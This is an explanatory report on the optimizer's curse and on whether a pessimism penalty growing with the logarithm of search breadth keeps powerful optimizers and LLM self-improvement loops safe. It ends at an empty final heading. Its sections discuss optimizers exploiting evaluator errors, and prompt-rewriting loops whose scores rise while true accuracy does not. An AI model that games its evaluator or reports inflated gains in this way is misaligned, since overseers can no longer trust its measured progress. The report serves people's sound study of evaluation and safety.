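# Whether pessimism that grows with the logarithm of search breadth makes stronger search safe

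## The logarithmic rule and what it assumes

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that appears when someone scores several options, each with some error, and picks the one with the highest score. On average, that option is worth less than its score. This happens even when the scoring is unbiased, because picking the highest score favors overestimated options as well as good ones.

The effect matters in artificial intelligence because many systems work by search. A developer might have a language model write a hundred answers to one question and keep the one that scores highest on a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. Having more answers to choose from makes the developer more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that the reward model overrates.

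A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, the discount a search must apply to its own results grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. Most of the dispute is about those conditions. If they hold in practice, a search a thousand times wider needs only slightly more caution, and there is much less reason to worry that powerful optimizers will exploit the flaws in their scoring.

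The *evaluator* is whatever scores the options in place of their true value, such as a reward model, a test set or a grader. The *overestimate* for an option is the evaluator's score minus the option's true value, so it is negative when the score is too low. *Search breadth*, written N, is the number of options that a search compares. A *pessimism penalty* is the amount a cautious searcher subtracts from a score to allow for possible overestimation. The *logarithmic rule* is the claim that this penalty need grow only with the logarithm of search breadth, or with the square root of that logarithm.

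### Three options worth nothing

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each is right on average. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is still worth zero, so the analyst should expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

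Equal options are in a sense the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the true values are −1, 0 and +1 instead, the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment drops to 0.54. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, attribute to an error in their simulation. The corrected disappointment shrinks much more slowly than the 2006 figures did as the options move apart. When neighboring options are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, compared with 0.05 in the 2006 paper.

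The curse holds even when the options have different true values and the errors are not normal. The option the analyst picks scores at least as high as the truly best option and has a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The errors do not affect which option is truly best, so if scores are unbiased, that option's overestimate averages zero. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

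The pick can still be a good one. The error is in the naive forecast of its value, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*. If every score is equally reliable, the searcher subtracts the same penalty from every option, so the ranking doesn't change. The penalty then matters only when the searcher compares the winner with something outside the search, such as doing nothing. If some scores are less reliable than others, the penalty can change which option wins. For example, a score of 11.5 with a standard deviation of 2 beats a score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, but subtracting two standard deviations from each lowers them to 7.5 and 8, so the second option wins.

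(Smith and Winkler's own remedy was Bayesian: shrink each estimate toward a prior guess before comparing.)

### The derivation

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the expected disappointment for equal options with independent normal errors as σ, the standard deviation of the errors, times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That expected maximum has no simple formula, but it has a simple upper bound, which also holds for many errors that are neither normal nor independent.

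The ceiling depends on one assumption about each option's overestimate X: for every number s, the average of exp(sX) is at most exp(s²σ²/2). Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian, and this report calls them *light-tailed*. Large errors must be about as rare as those of a normal distribution with scale σ, or rarer. A normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ meets the condition with equality. The condition also requires the average error to be zero, so it excludes any option that the evaluator overrates on average.

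*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Rigollet and Hütter, 2023) gives the proof in a few lines. Here, M is the largest of the N overestimates X₁ to X_N, E denotes an average over the evaluator's errors, and s is any positive number.

1. The exponential function curves upward, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality): exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)].
2. M is one of the X's, and exponentials are always positive, so exp(sM) is at most the sum of all N terms exp(sXᵢ). By the light-tail assumption each term averages at most exp(s²σ²/2). Hence E[exp(sM)] ≤ N·exp(s²σ²/2).
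3. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/s + sσ²/2.
4. The number s was free, so choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is s = √(2 ln N)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and they add up to the result: E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

The winner's overestimate is one of the N overestimates, so it cannot exceed M, and the ceiling applies to it whether or not the options are equal in true value. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) traces this argument to work by Pisier in 1983.

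The logarithm enters at the second step. Adding options multiplies the sum of exponentials by the number of options, and taking the logarithm turns that multiplication into a small addition. The table compares the ceiling with the exact figure for independent normal errors.

| Search breadth N | Expected maximum of N normal errors | Ceiling σ√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
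| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls the ceiling nearly sharp for independent normal errors. Going from ten options to a million multiplies the ceiling by less than two and a half. Doubling the penalty requires raising N to the fourth power.

An average is a weak promise, however. A searcher may want a penalty large enough that, with high probability, no option at all has an overestimate beyond it. The union bound supplies one. The chance that at least one of N things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, and a light-tailed error exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²). So the chance that any of the N overestimates exceeds t is at most N·exp(−t²/2σ²). Set this equal to a tolerable risk δ and solve for t:

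t = σ√(2 ln(N/δ))

With δ at 5%, the penalty is 3.26σ for ten options and 5.80σ for a million. This is larger than the average-case figure but grows just as slowly. It also has the practical advantage of holding for all the options at once, and therefore for whichever one the search picks.

### What the proof needs

The rule does not assume that the errors are independent. To combine the errors, the proof uses only the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which holds however the terms depend on one another. Dependence does affect how close the largest error comes to the bound, on average. Rigollet and Hütter describe the two extremes. If the errors are independent and normal, the maximum climbs past any fixed level as N grows. If all N errors are the same random number, the maximum is that number however large N is.

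Smith and Winkler give a small example of this, which Ben-Haim reproduces. Two equally good options each get an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is high, and the analyst will pick it. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the disappointment averages zero. Real estimates often share errors. For example, several plans for one oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. A searcher who ignores shared errors and counts every option separately ends up too cautious, which is safer than not being cautious enough.

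If the errors have exponential tails, which fall off more slowly than a normal distribution's, the largest of a million independent errors averages about 13.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for normal errors. The penalty then has to grow with the logarithm of the number of options, N, instead of the square root of that logarithm. That growth is still slow, but power-law tails require the penalty to grow as a power of N. If the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t³, the largest error grows like the cube root of N, so a thousand times as many options requires a penalty ten times as large.

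The searcher also has to know σ. The ceiling is proportional to σ and barely changes with N, so mistakes about σ matter far more than mistakes about N. In a search over a million options, if σ is really twice what the searcher assumed, the penalty has to double, just as it would if there were really 10²⁴ options. One natural way to measure σ is to see how much several evaluators disagree, but their disagreement reflects only the errors they do not share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, so such a panel could agree closely and still be far wrong.

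The last requirement is a complete count of the options. The proof adds up terms for options fixed before anyone sees the errors, but a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next does not work from a fixed list. Suppose a design has 20 switches and every setting is actually equally good. The evaluator's error has standard deviation σ and is the sum of 20 independent normal contributions with equal variance, one for each switch. Flipping a switch changes the sign of its contribution. The searcher starts with every switch up, flips each in turn, and keeps the flip if the score rises.

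This search scores 21 designs. With N = 21 the ceiling is 2.47σ, yet the final design has an average overestimate of 3.57σ, because the search has turned all 20 contributions positive. N should instead count every design the search could have ended on if the errors had been different. There are 2²⁰ of these, about a million, which gives a ceiling of 5.27σ, well above the average overestimate.

A search's *reachable set* is every option it could have ended on if the evaluator's errors had been different. A safe count has to cover this whole set, which can contain far more options than the search scored. Errors shared between options lower the count needed. The *effective breadth* of a search is the number that gives the right correction when put into the rule, and it can be well above or well below the number of options scored.

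### The reassuring reading

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the web forum LessWrong, turned this piece of statistics into a proposal for keeping powerful optimizers safe. *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning* considers an agent with too little computing power to work out the exact value of each option. Its estimates therefore contain errors, and if it simply picks the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated. Particle physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. The more places they search for a signal, the more likely they are to find a fluke. Dearnaley proposes that the agent subtract some number of standard deviations from every estimate and choose the option with the highest resulting lower bound.

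The number of standard deviations to subtract depends on the number of options. With 40 options and normal errors, about two estimates will be off by two standard deviations or more, one of them upward, so Dearnaley subtracts two. For 200,000 options the post's figure is five, although on average one normal error in 200,000 exceeds about 4.4 standard deviations. The gap is harmless in itself, but it means the two penalties give different amounts of protection. If the errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one of 40 exceeds two standard deviations, but only about a 6% chance that any of 200,000 exceeds five. A penalty of two roughly covers the typical overestimate of a winner, while a penalty of five very likely covers the error in every option.

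The proposal is reassuring because the caution it requires grows slowly with the number of options. Dearnaley concludes from this that a count accurate to within about an order of magnitude is already a big help, which is correct under the proof's assumptions. A searcher who thinks there are a million options when there are ten million would use a ceiling of 5.26σ instead of 5.68σ, which is a small error.

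Dearnaley had described a superintelligence that searches over every achievable state of the world and is pessimistic enough to offset the size of the search. In a comment thread, a critic of powerful search compared this to hiring a childminder by searching for the highest ratio of quality to cost and patching up the results afterwards. The critic thought this was probably fine when searching over 20 local childminders, but "really dangerous" when searching over every possible arrangement of matter in a space of eight cubic meters.

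Dearnaley replied that the proposal already dealt with this quantitatively. Choosing among 20 childminders takes just over four bits of selection. Choosing among arrangements of matter takes a large multiple of Avogadro's number of bits, so the penalty has to be far heavier and the search has to stay much closer to what the agent already knows well. The critic agreed to read the longer argument but remained skeptical. The critic answered that the space of arrangements would contain things bad in ways nobody understands, and that it would be better to start with a human being and then do interviews and drug tests.

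The rule gives a ceiling of 2.4σ for 20 childminders and about 900 billion σ for a search of 6 × 10²³ bits, roughly Avogadro's number. The same formula applies to both, and it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. But the number of possible objects grows exponentially with the size of the object, which cancels the logarithm, so the penalty grows with the square root of the number of bits needed to describe an option.

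The same is true of more modest searches. Rigollet and Hütter consider an evaluator whose error is a linear function of d adjustable parameters, confined to a ball of radius one. The ball contains infinitely many options, yet the expected largest overestimate is at most 4σ√d, because a net of at most 6ᵈ points can approximate all of them. With independent normal errors, the expected largest overestimate is close to σ√d, so the penalty for 10,000 parameters is around 100σ.

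So Dearnaley's reply is arithmetically correct, but it removes much of the reassurance. A penalty of 100σ, let alone 900 billion, would rule out every option except those whose value the agent knows almost exactly. The reply also assumes that the errors stay light-tailed too far from the mean for anyone to check. The critic's last point raises a more basic problem than the size of the penalty, because options that are "bad in ways nobody understands" are options whose σ the agent has got wrong.

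Dearnaley acknowledges much of this in the original post, calling the premises "a fairly long set of fairly unlikely assumptions" and going through them. Errors may have fatter tails than a normal distribution, for instance when one of the agent's prior beliefs was seriously flawed. Options may share causes of error, and working out how much they share could get very complicated. When options vary continuously, nearby ones have nearly the same error and do not count as separate draws, so the effective number of draws is finite but "may be hard to estimate." Dearnaley also warns that options far from anything the agent has observed are likely to have much larger errors, mainly because the agent may be missing a hypothesis that matters only for such options.

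The post gives a partial answer to the counting problem. Most options are too poor to win whatever their errors, so the agent can count only those close enough to the top to win, calculate a smaller penalty from that count, and repeat until the count and penalty stop changing. Dearnaley thinks that this makes the initial count unimportant and leaves the correlation between errors as the only quantity that is hard to estimate. The procedure removes hopeless options, but it doesn't correct for a wrong σ or a fat tail, because it uses the assumed error bars to decide which options are hopeless.

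One reader suggested an experiment in which someone would train a varied batch of AI agents, pick the best on simple tests, and then test those much more thoroughly. Someone replying under the post questioned whether this was needed, since physicists routinely correct for the look-elsewhere effect. They do, but they can usually measure their background noise and list the places where they looked, while an AI developer may not be able to do either.

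Three objections to the logarithmic rule follow from this. First, the rule needs a value for σ, and the error bounds that theory provides for deep networks are often *vacuous*, meaning too loose to rule anything out, such as a bound of 600 on an error that cannot exceed 1. Second, a model that generates its answers instead of choosing them from a list has no obvious search breadth to put into the formula. Third, capable optimizers select for systematic errors instead of drawing errors at random. Systematic errors do not average zero, and an allowance for bad luck is not meant to cover them.

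## Self-improvement loops that keep the best of K proposals

Some language-model systems improve themselves by proposing K changes, such as K rewrites of their own instructions. The system scores each change on a small test, keeps the best if it beats the current version, and repeats the process from there. This case favors the logarithmic rule because the search breadth in each round is K, and much of the error in the scores comes from chance in which questions the test contains.

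In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) modeled how far the scores in such loops overstate real progress, then ran the loops to check.

### Reliability and the winner's overstatement

In the model, the measured effect of a change is its true effect plus noise. The true effect is the change in accuracy over all questions of the relevant kind, and the noise arises because a test includes only a sample of those questions. Suppose the true effects of the K proposals have standard deviation s, the noise has standard deviation e, and both are normal and independent. The measured effects then have variance σ² = s² + e². *Reliability* is the share of that variance that comes from the true effects, s²/σ².

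1. The winner's measured effect exceeds the average proposal's by σ·m on average, where m is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand).
2. Reliability is also the slope of the best prediction of true effects from measured ones. A proposal that measures x points above the average is truly better than average by about reliability × x. The winner's true advantage therefore averages reliability × σ·m.
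3. The overstatement is the difference between the two: (1 − reliability) × σ × m.

If proposals' scores have a reliability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten proposals looks 1.5 points better than it is. Searching a thousand proposals instead raises this overstatement by 1.7 points, to 3.2. The winner's true advantage over the average proposal also rises from 1.5 to 3.2 points, so the wider search still finds a better proposal even after the overstatement is subtracted.

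The size of the test matters more than the number of proposals. Cutting the test to a quarter of its questions doubles the noise. In this example, that lowers reliability to 0.2 and raises the overstatement for ten proposals from 1.5 to 3.9 points, a larger increase than searching a hundred times as widely would cause.

The formula leaves out an error that all K proposals share. The loop compares every proposal with the same current version on the same questions, so if the current version scores low on them by chance, all K proposals look better by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which proposal wins, and it averages zero on a fresh test.

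The formula also describes the best proposal before the loop decides whether to keep it. Hu and Tang give the example of a single harmful proposal whose true effect is −e, where e is the standard deviation of the noise. With K = 1, the formula gives an overstatement of zero. But the loop keeps the proposal only when noise lifts its measured gain above zero, and in those cases the measured gain exceeds the true effect by 1.53e on average. This is consistent with the logarithmic rule's ceiling, which applies to the average over all decisions, including those in which the loop changes nothing. A developer who looks only at accepted changes needs a larger discount.

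### What happened in real loops

Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77) and grade-school math (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received four of its failures and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored the rewrites on the same 16, 64 or 256 questions every round. Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never used.

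Most rewrites made the instructions worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the version they were meant to replace. When rewrites were tested on 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite in its round was 1 to 51% of its measured advantage. The normal model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064 across test sizes from 8 to 256 questions.

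The table shows results from the main study, whose hypotheses were fixed in advance. The comparison with the model is a later analysis of the same runs. "Inflation" is the current version's test score minus its accuracy on the 600 separate questions, minus the same gap for the starting instruction. All figures are in percentage points.

| Questions in the test | Overstatement of changes accepted in round 1 | Overstatement the model predicts | Inflation, rounds 1–3 | Inflation, rounds 11–20 |
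|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

In round 1, the model's predictions match the observed overstatement only on average. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the estimated effect of the four accepted changes was 12.9 points too high.

Inflation kept growing slowly over the rounds. With 16 questions it less than doubled, while the number of rewrites tried rose from at most 12 to between 44 and 80. The formula doesn't strictly cover these later rounds, because it assumes a fresh test and the loop reused the old one. The measured effects of later changes were inflated by less than the formula gives, 5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 questions. A possible reason, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, is that a version that won partly by luck has an inflated score, which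 the next proposal has to beat.

By the end, test scores were 13 to 20 points above true accuracy in the loops with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it in those with 256. On Banking77, the 16-question loops raised their test score by 12.5 points while true accuracy changed by −0.6 ± 0.7 points. Larger tests also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K. On TREC, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

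Breadth is harder to count when the search is more complex. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, keeps a growing pool of candidates, uses their validation scores to decide which to develop further, and returns the one with the best score. In one set of runs on TREC with 16 validation questions, the pool held 91 programs. The winner's score implied a gain of 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5, an overstatement of 26.5 points with a standard error of 6.9. The formula with K = 91 predicts an overstatement of only 14.1 points. Breadth alone would explain the difference only if the effective K were several hundred thousand. Chance or a poor estimate of the noise could explain some of it, but across the GEPA runs with large overstatements, the actual overstatement was always 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction.

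### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If luck accounts for so much of the measured gain, the loop could demand more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a rule that works like a betting game. The loop starts with a stake of 1. For each question that only one of the two versions gets right, it bets half its current stake that the new version is the one that got it right. It accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

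ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in small Qwen models, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. A simple rule that kept every change that raised the score accepted 3 or more changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not help. The betting rule accepted only the removal of that instruction. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the betting rule raised accuracy by 74 points with little variation between runs, while the simple rule raised it by an average of 54 points with large variation.

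Hu and Tang got a less encouraging result over whole runs, although strict rules helped in isolated decisions on fresh questions. In those decisions, with 16 questions, the simple rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and a rule that shrank each score using results from a pilot run did 0.77 points better. In complete loops that reused the test, the same kind of shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule (standard error 1.1), and choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). On TREC, a conventional significance test ended 7.4 points below the simple rule for one model and 12.3 points below for the other.

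The size of the improvements helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A large improvement easily passes a strict test, but much of the TREC loops' progress came from improvements too small to confirm with 16 questions. In eight runs with the smaller model, the significance test accepted 2 changes and the simple rule accepted 22, of which 4 were harmful. Lock-in may also have made the simple rule somewhat stricter. When Hu and Tang drew new questions every round, the loop accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3, though they compared only three runs of each kind.

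Correcting the winner's score may also fail to produce a better winner for a more general reason. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for randomized experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected scores were best for picking the right option, even where other methods estimated its value more accurately.

### Three ways to correct the score

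Shrinkage multiplies each proposal's measured advantage over its round's average by the estimated reliability. It doesn't require a count of proposals, because a wider search produces a winner with a larger measured advantage, and the correction grows in proportion. The loop can also estimate reliability from its own records, by comparing the variation in proposals' scores to the variation expected from sampling noise alone. Across 151 runs with 16 questions, Hu and Tang found that shrinkage cut the average overstatement of the reported gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a single report fell only from 15.5 to 10.7 points, because shrinkage can't remove the error that all proposals in a round share.

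*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) calculates the logarithmic rule's penalty for four runs of two prompt optimizers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The penalty is the standard error of the measured gain multiplied by √(2 ln K), with K between 3 and 20. In three runs the measured gain was smaller than the penalty (1.3 points against 3.8, 6.0 against 8.3, and 0.8 against 7.9), and on new questions those gains disappeared or became losses. In the fourth run the gain was 6.0 points against a penalty of 3.4, and 4.4 points of it remained on new questions.

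Four runs are too few to establish a threshold, and a later run on a different model did not fit it. In that run, one optimizer's validation score rose by 15.6 points, about twice the allowance calculated for the same optimizer and task on DeepSeek, but accuracy on new questions fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula only as a rough diagnostic.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) concentrates the correction on candidates near the top, much as Dearnaley proposed counting only the options that could win. If one candidate is far ahead, its confidence interval is close to the ordinary interval for a single candidate. Zrnic and Fithian prove that their intervals contain the winner's true value as often as stated, no matter how the errors depend on one another.

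Rescoring the winner on fresh questions is the simplest correction, and the number of evaluations it needs does not depend on K. In the loops with 16 questions, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used to score proposals. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred fresh questions.

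Other prompt-optimization studies also found smaller gains on separate test questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on only 24 tasks raised reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

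The fresh questions can't be used in the search. If a developer rescores several finalists on them and reports the best score, the optimizer's curse returns on a smaller scale. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) handle this by fixing the shortlist and then repeatedly splitting a new set of questions in two. They use one part to weight the finalists and the other to score the result. Their guarantee is conditional on the finished search and its shortlist.

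### A second check on prompt optimization

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the gain that chance alone would give the best of many prompts. They resampled the test examples 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains so that no prompt was better on average than the starting prompt, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. Because every prompt faced the same resampled examples, the method accounts for shared errors without estimating an effective breadth.

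The score was a prompt's accuracy on its worst group of examples, with both answer classes weighted equally. On CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the average of 2.7 points expected from chance. On MultiNLI, a test of detecting contradictions, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points. That gain was probably real, because chance would produce an average gain of 1.4 points and exceed 3.0 only 5% of the time.

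These figures also show how much effective breadth can vary. The average confidence interval on MultiNLI implies a standard error of about 1.0 point per prompt. If the prompts were equally noisy, about eight independent prompts would produce a chance gain of 1.4 points, so the 33 prompts had an effective breadth of roughly eight. The same calculation for CivilComments gives about 36, the full number of prompts. Marchenko and Somov attribute the difference to the worst group, which often changed between resamples on CivilComments, making the prompts' errors less alike.

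### What fresh data cannot fix

Developers can use the logarithmic rule in these loops because they know K and can measure the noise. Each score is an average of right-or-wrong results on randomly drawn questions, so the errors are light-tailed for any proposal written without seeing the test, and developers can estimate their scale from the question-by-question results. Fresh questions then provide a check that doesn't rely on the formula. The rule and fresh questions from the same source address only luck in the choice of questions, so neither corrects for a test that measures the wrong thing.

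The DeepSeek gain that passed the logarithmic allowance is a mild example. It came from a math test, and Giummarra and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model giving complete answers in a form the scoring program could read, not to better mathematics. This is real progress for a developer who wants readable answers, but much less for one who wants a model that is better at math. Testing the model on more new questions would not reveal the difference if the same program scored them.

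Marchenko and Somov found a similar problem when they changed the model. Four prompts had produced statistically significant gains on Gemma 3 12B for the group that initially did worst. They ran the same prompts on two other models that were about as accurate. None of the gains held up on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. The original gains were real for Gemma, but they were weak evidence of how good the prompts were in general.

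The error can be much larger when the evaluator is a trained model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied decisions where a model must predict results that nobody has observed. A common safeguard is to train one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. They show that this fails if the two models have the same bias, because the search favors policies that both overrate. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with outcomes set so that no policy could beat random assignment, and the standard model-based methods still reported employment gains of around 60%.

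## Error bounds for large neural networks

Training a neural network is also a search, over all possible settings of the network's parameters, which far outnumber the K rewrites of an instruction. The evaluator is the training set, and the overestimate is the network's accuracy on the training examples minus its accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The first objection to the logarithmic rule is that a search this wide makes the penalty too large to be useful.

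### The penalty for a whole network

The standard bound for such a search holds for every network in a set F at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

F is the set of networks that training could return, and |F| is its size. n is the number of training examples, which must be drawn independently from the same population as the new examples. Error is the average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of wrong answers, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the bound fails.

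*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proves the bound in two steps. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one network's training error is misleading, and the union bound extends the limit to all the networks in F. The result is the high-probability penalty from the first section, σ√(2 ln(N/δ)). Here the search breadth N is |F|, and σ is 1/(2√n) because the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 has light-tailed error with that σ.

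A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes 112 billion bits to write down, so F can contain up to 2 to the power of 112 billion networks, and ln|F| is about 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With 100,000 training examples, the penalty is about 620. Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is useless, even though it depends only on the logarithm of |F|. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take about 39 billion examples, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a hundred times as many.

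Suppose the effect of training can be written in 8,000 bits. Then F contains at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ networks, and the penalty falls to about 0.17. The table shows the penalty for other lengths, with 100,000 examples and a δ of 5%.

| Bits needed to describe what training did | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 |
| 112 billion | 620 |

The penalty grows with the square root of the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. It passes 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example, so the bound is useful only if the description takes fewer bits than that.

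### How to justify a smaller count

The proof needs a count of reachable networks that does not depend on the training examples, because a count that did could leave out part of the search's breadth. The claim that training probably reaches only a few of the possible networks is therefore not enough.

Compression bounds replace the penalty based on ln|F| with one based on the length of a network's description in a code that the developer fixes in advance. The union bound can divide the risk δ unequally, giving each network a share of 2 to the power of minus its code length. These shares add up to at most 1 as long as no network's code is the beginning of another's. A network that takes C bits then gets a penalty based on C × ln 2, plus a small term for marking where the code ends. The bound covers every network that the code can describe, so the developer can train in any way and compress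 afterwards. The penalty is small if the trained network compresses well; otherwise the bound still holds but is too loose to be informative.

The code has to include only the change made by training. It can omit the base model if nobody used the training examples to build that model, which may be hard to verify when the examples are public and the base model learned from much of the internet.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalize the idea. The developer fixes a probability distribution P over networks before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, in which the penalty for losses between 0 and 1 is

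√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence, measures how far Q differs from P. If Q is a single network, the divergence is the logarithm of 1 over that network's probability under P, and a P based on code lengths gives essentially the compression bound. If Q is a distribution over networks near the trained one, the divergence can be much smaller, because Q specifies each parameter only roughly. The guarantee then applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q.

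It was at first unclear whether these bounds could work for deep networks. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could fit training sets with random labels. The same classifiers did well on new images when trained on real labels, so counting everything a network can represent does not distinguish the two cases. That year Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples, although the networks were small and had random noise in their weights.

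In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed problems on which trained networks made almost no errors on new data, but any bound on the largest gap between training and true error across a set of networks was nearly vacuous. This was true even when the set contained only networks that training was likely to return. A penalty based on a careful count of the reachable set can therefore still be far larger than necessary.

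### Certified language models

The strongest recent result concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of task.

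They shortened the description to a few thousand bits in three stages. First they trained a teacher with LoRA, a common method that leaves the base model frozen and trains small matrices added to it. Then they gave a second copy of the base model, the student, 3,984 trainable numbers and trained it to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions on the student's own attempts. Finally they rounded each number to one of five values. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's.

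| Task | Training problems | Bits in the student's update | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The last column comes from putting the other figures into Zhu and colleagues' formula. It includes 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems rather than on all of them. The database update is the longest but has the smallest penalty because it has over five times as many training problems as the others.

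The certified accuracy is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on accuracy on new problems. It was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. For database queries, Zhu and colleagues also certified the reward used in training, which runs from −1 for a malformed answer to 1 for a correct one. The base model averaged 0.04 and the student averaged 0.64, with a certified value of 0.56. Their formula seems to imply about 0.52, because the reward's range is twice that of accuracy, which doubles the penalty to 0.12. Either figure is far above the base model's average.

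A language model's answers are partly random, so the same update can pass a problem on one attempt and fail it on another. The proof treats the random numbers that generate an answer as part of the data, so each answer is a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the update. Breadth here is the number of possible updates, so analyzing the training search doesn't require counting the answers the model could write. That difficulty remains for a later search among the answers themselves.

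The bound also does not depend on how the developer found the update. Training the teacher used a great deal of directed search, but this adds nothing to the penalty because the code's count already includes every update the search could have ended on. In the example of the 20 switches, counting 2²⁰ designs instead of 21 gave the same protection. The bound protects only against luck in the draw of training problems. If the checking program accepts a wrong answer, the certified accuracy counts that answer as correct.

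The students kept 84 to 97% of the teachers' accuracy, and the guarantees do not cover the teachers. When Zhu and colleagues tried LoRA in its smallest standard form on the same 4-billion-parameter model, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding. Training the tiny update directly, without a teacher, lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that the method works for models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

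### Certified evaluators

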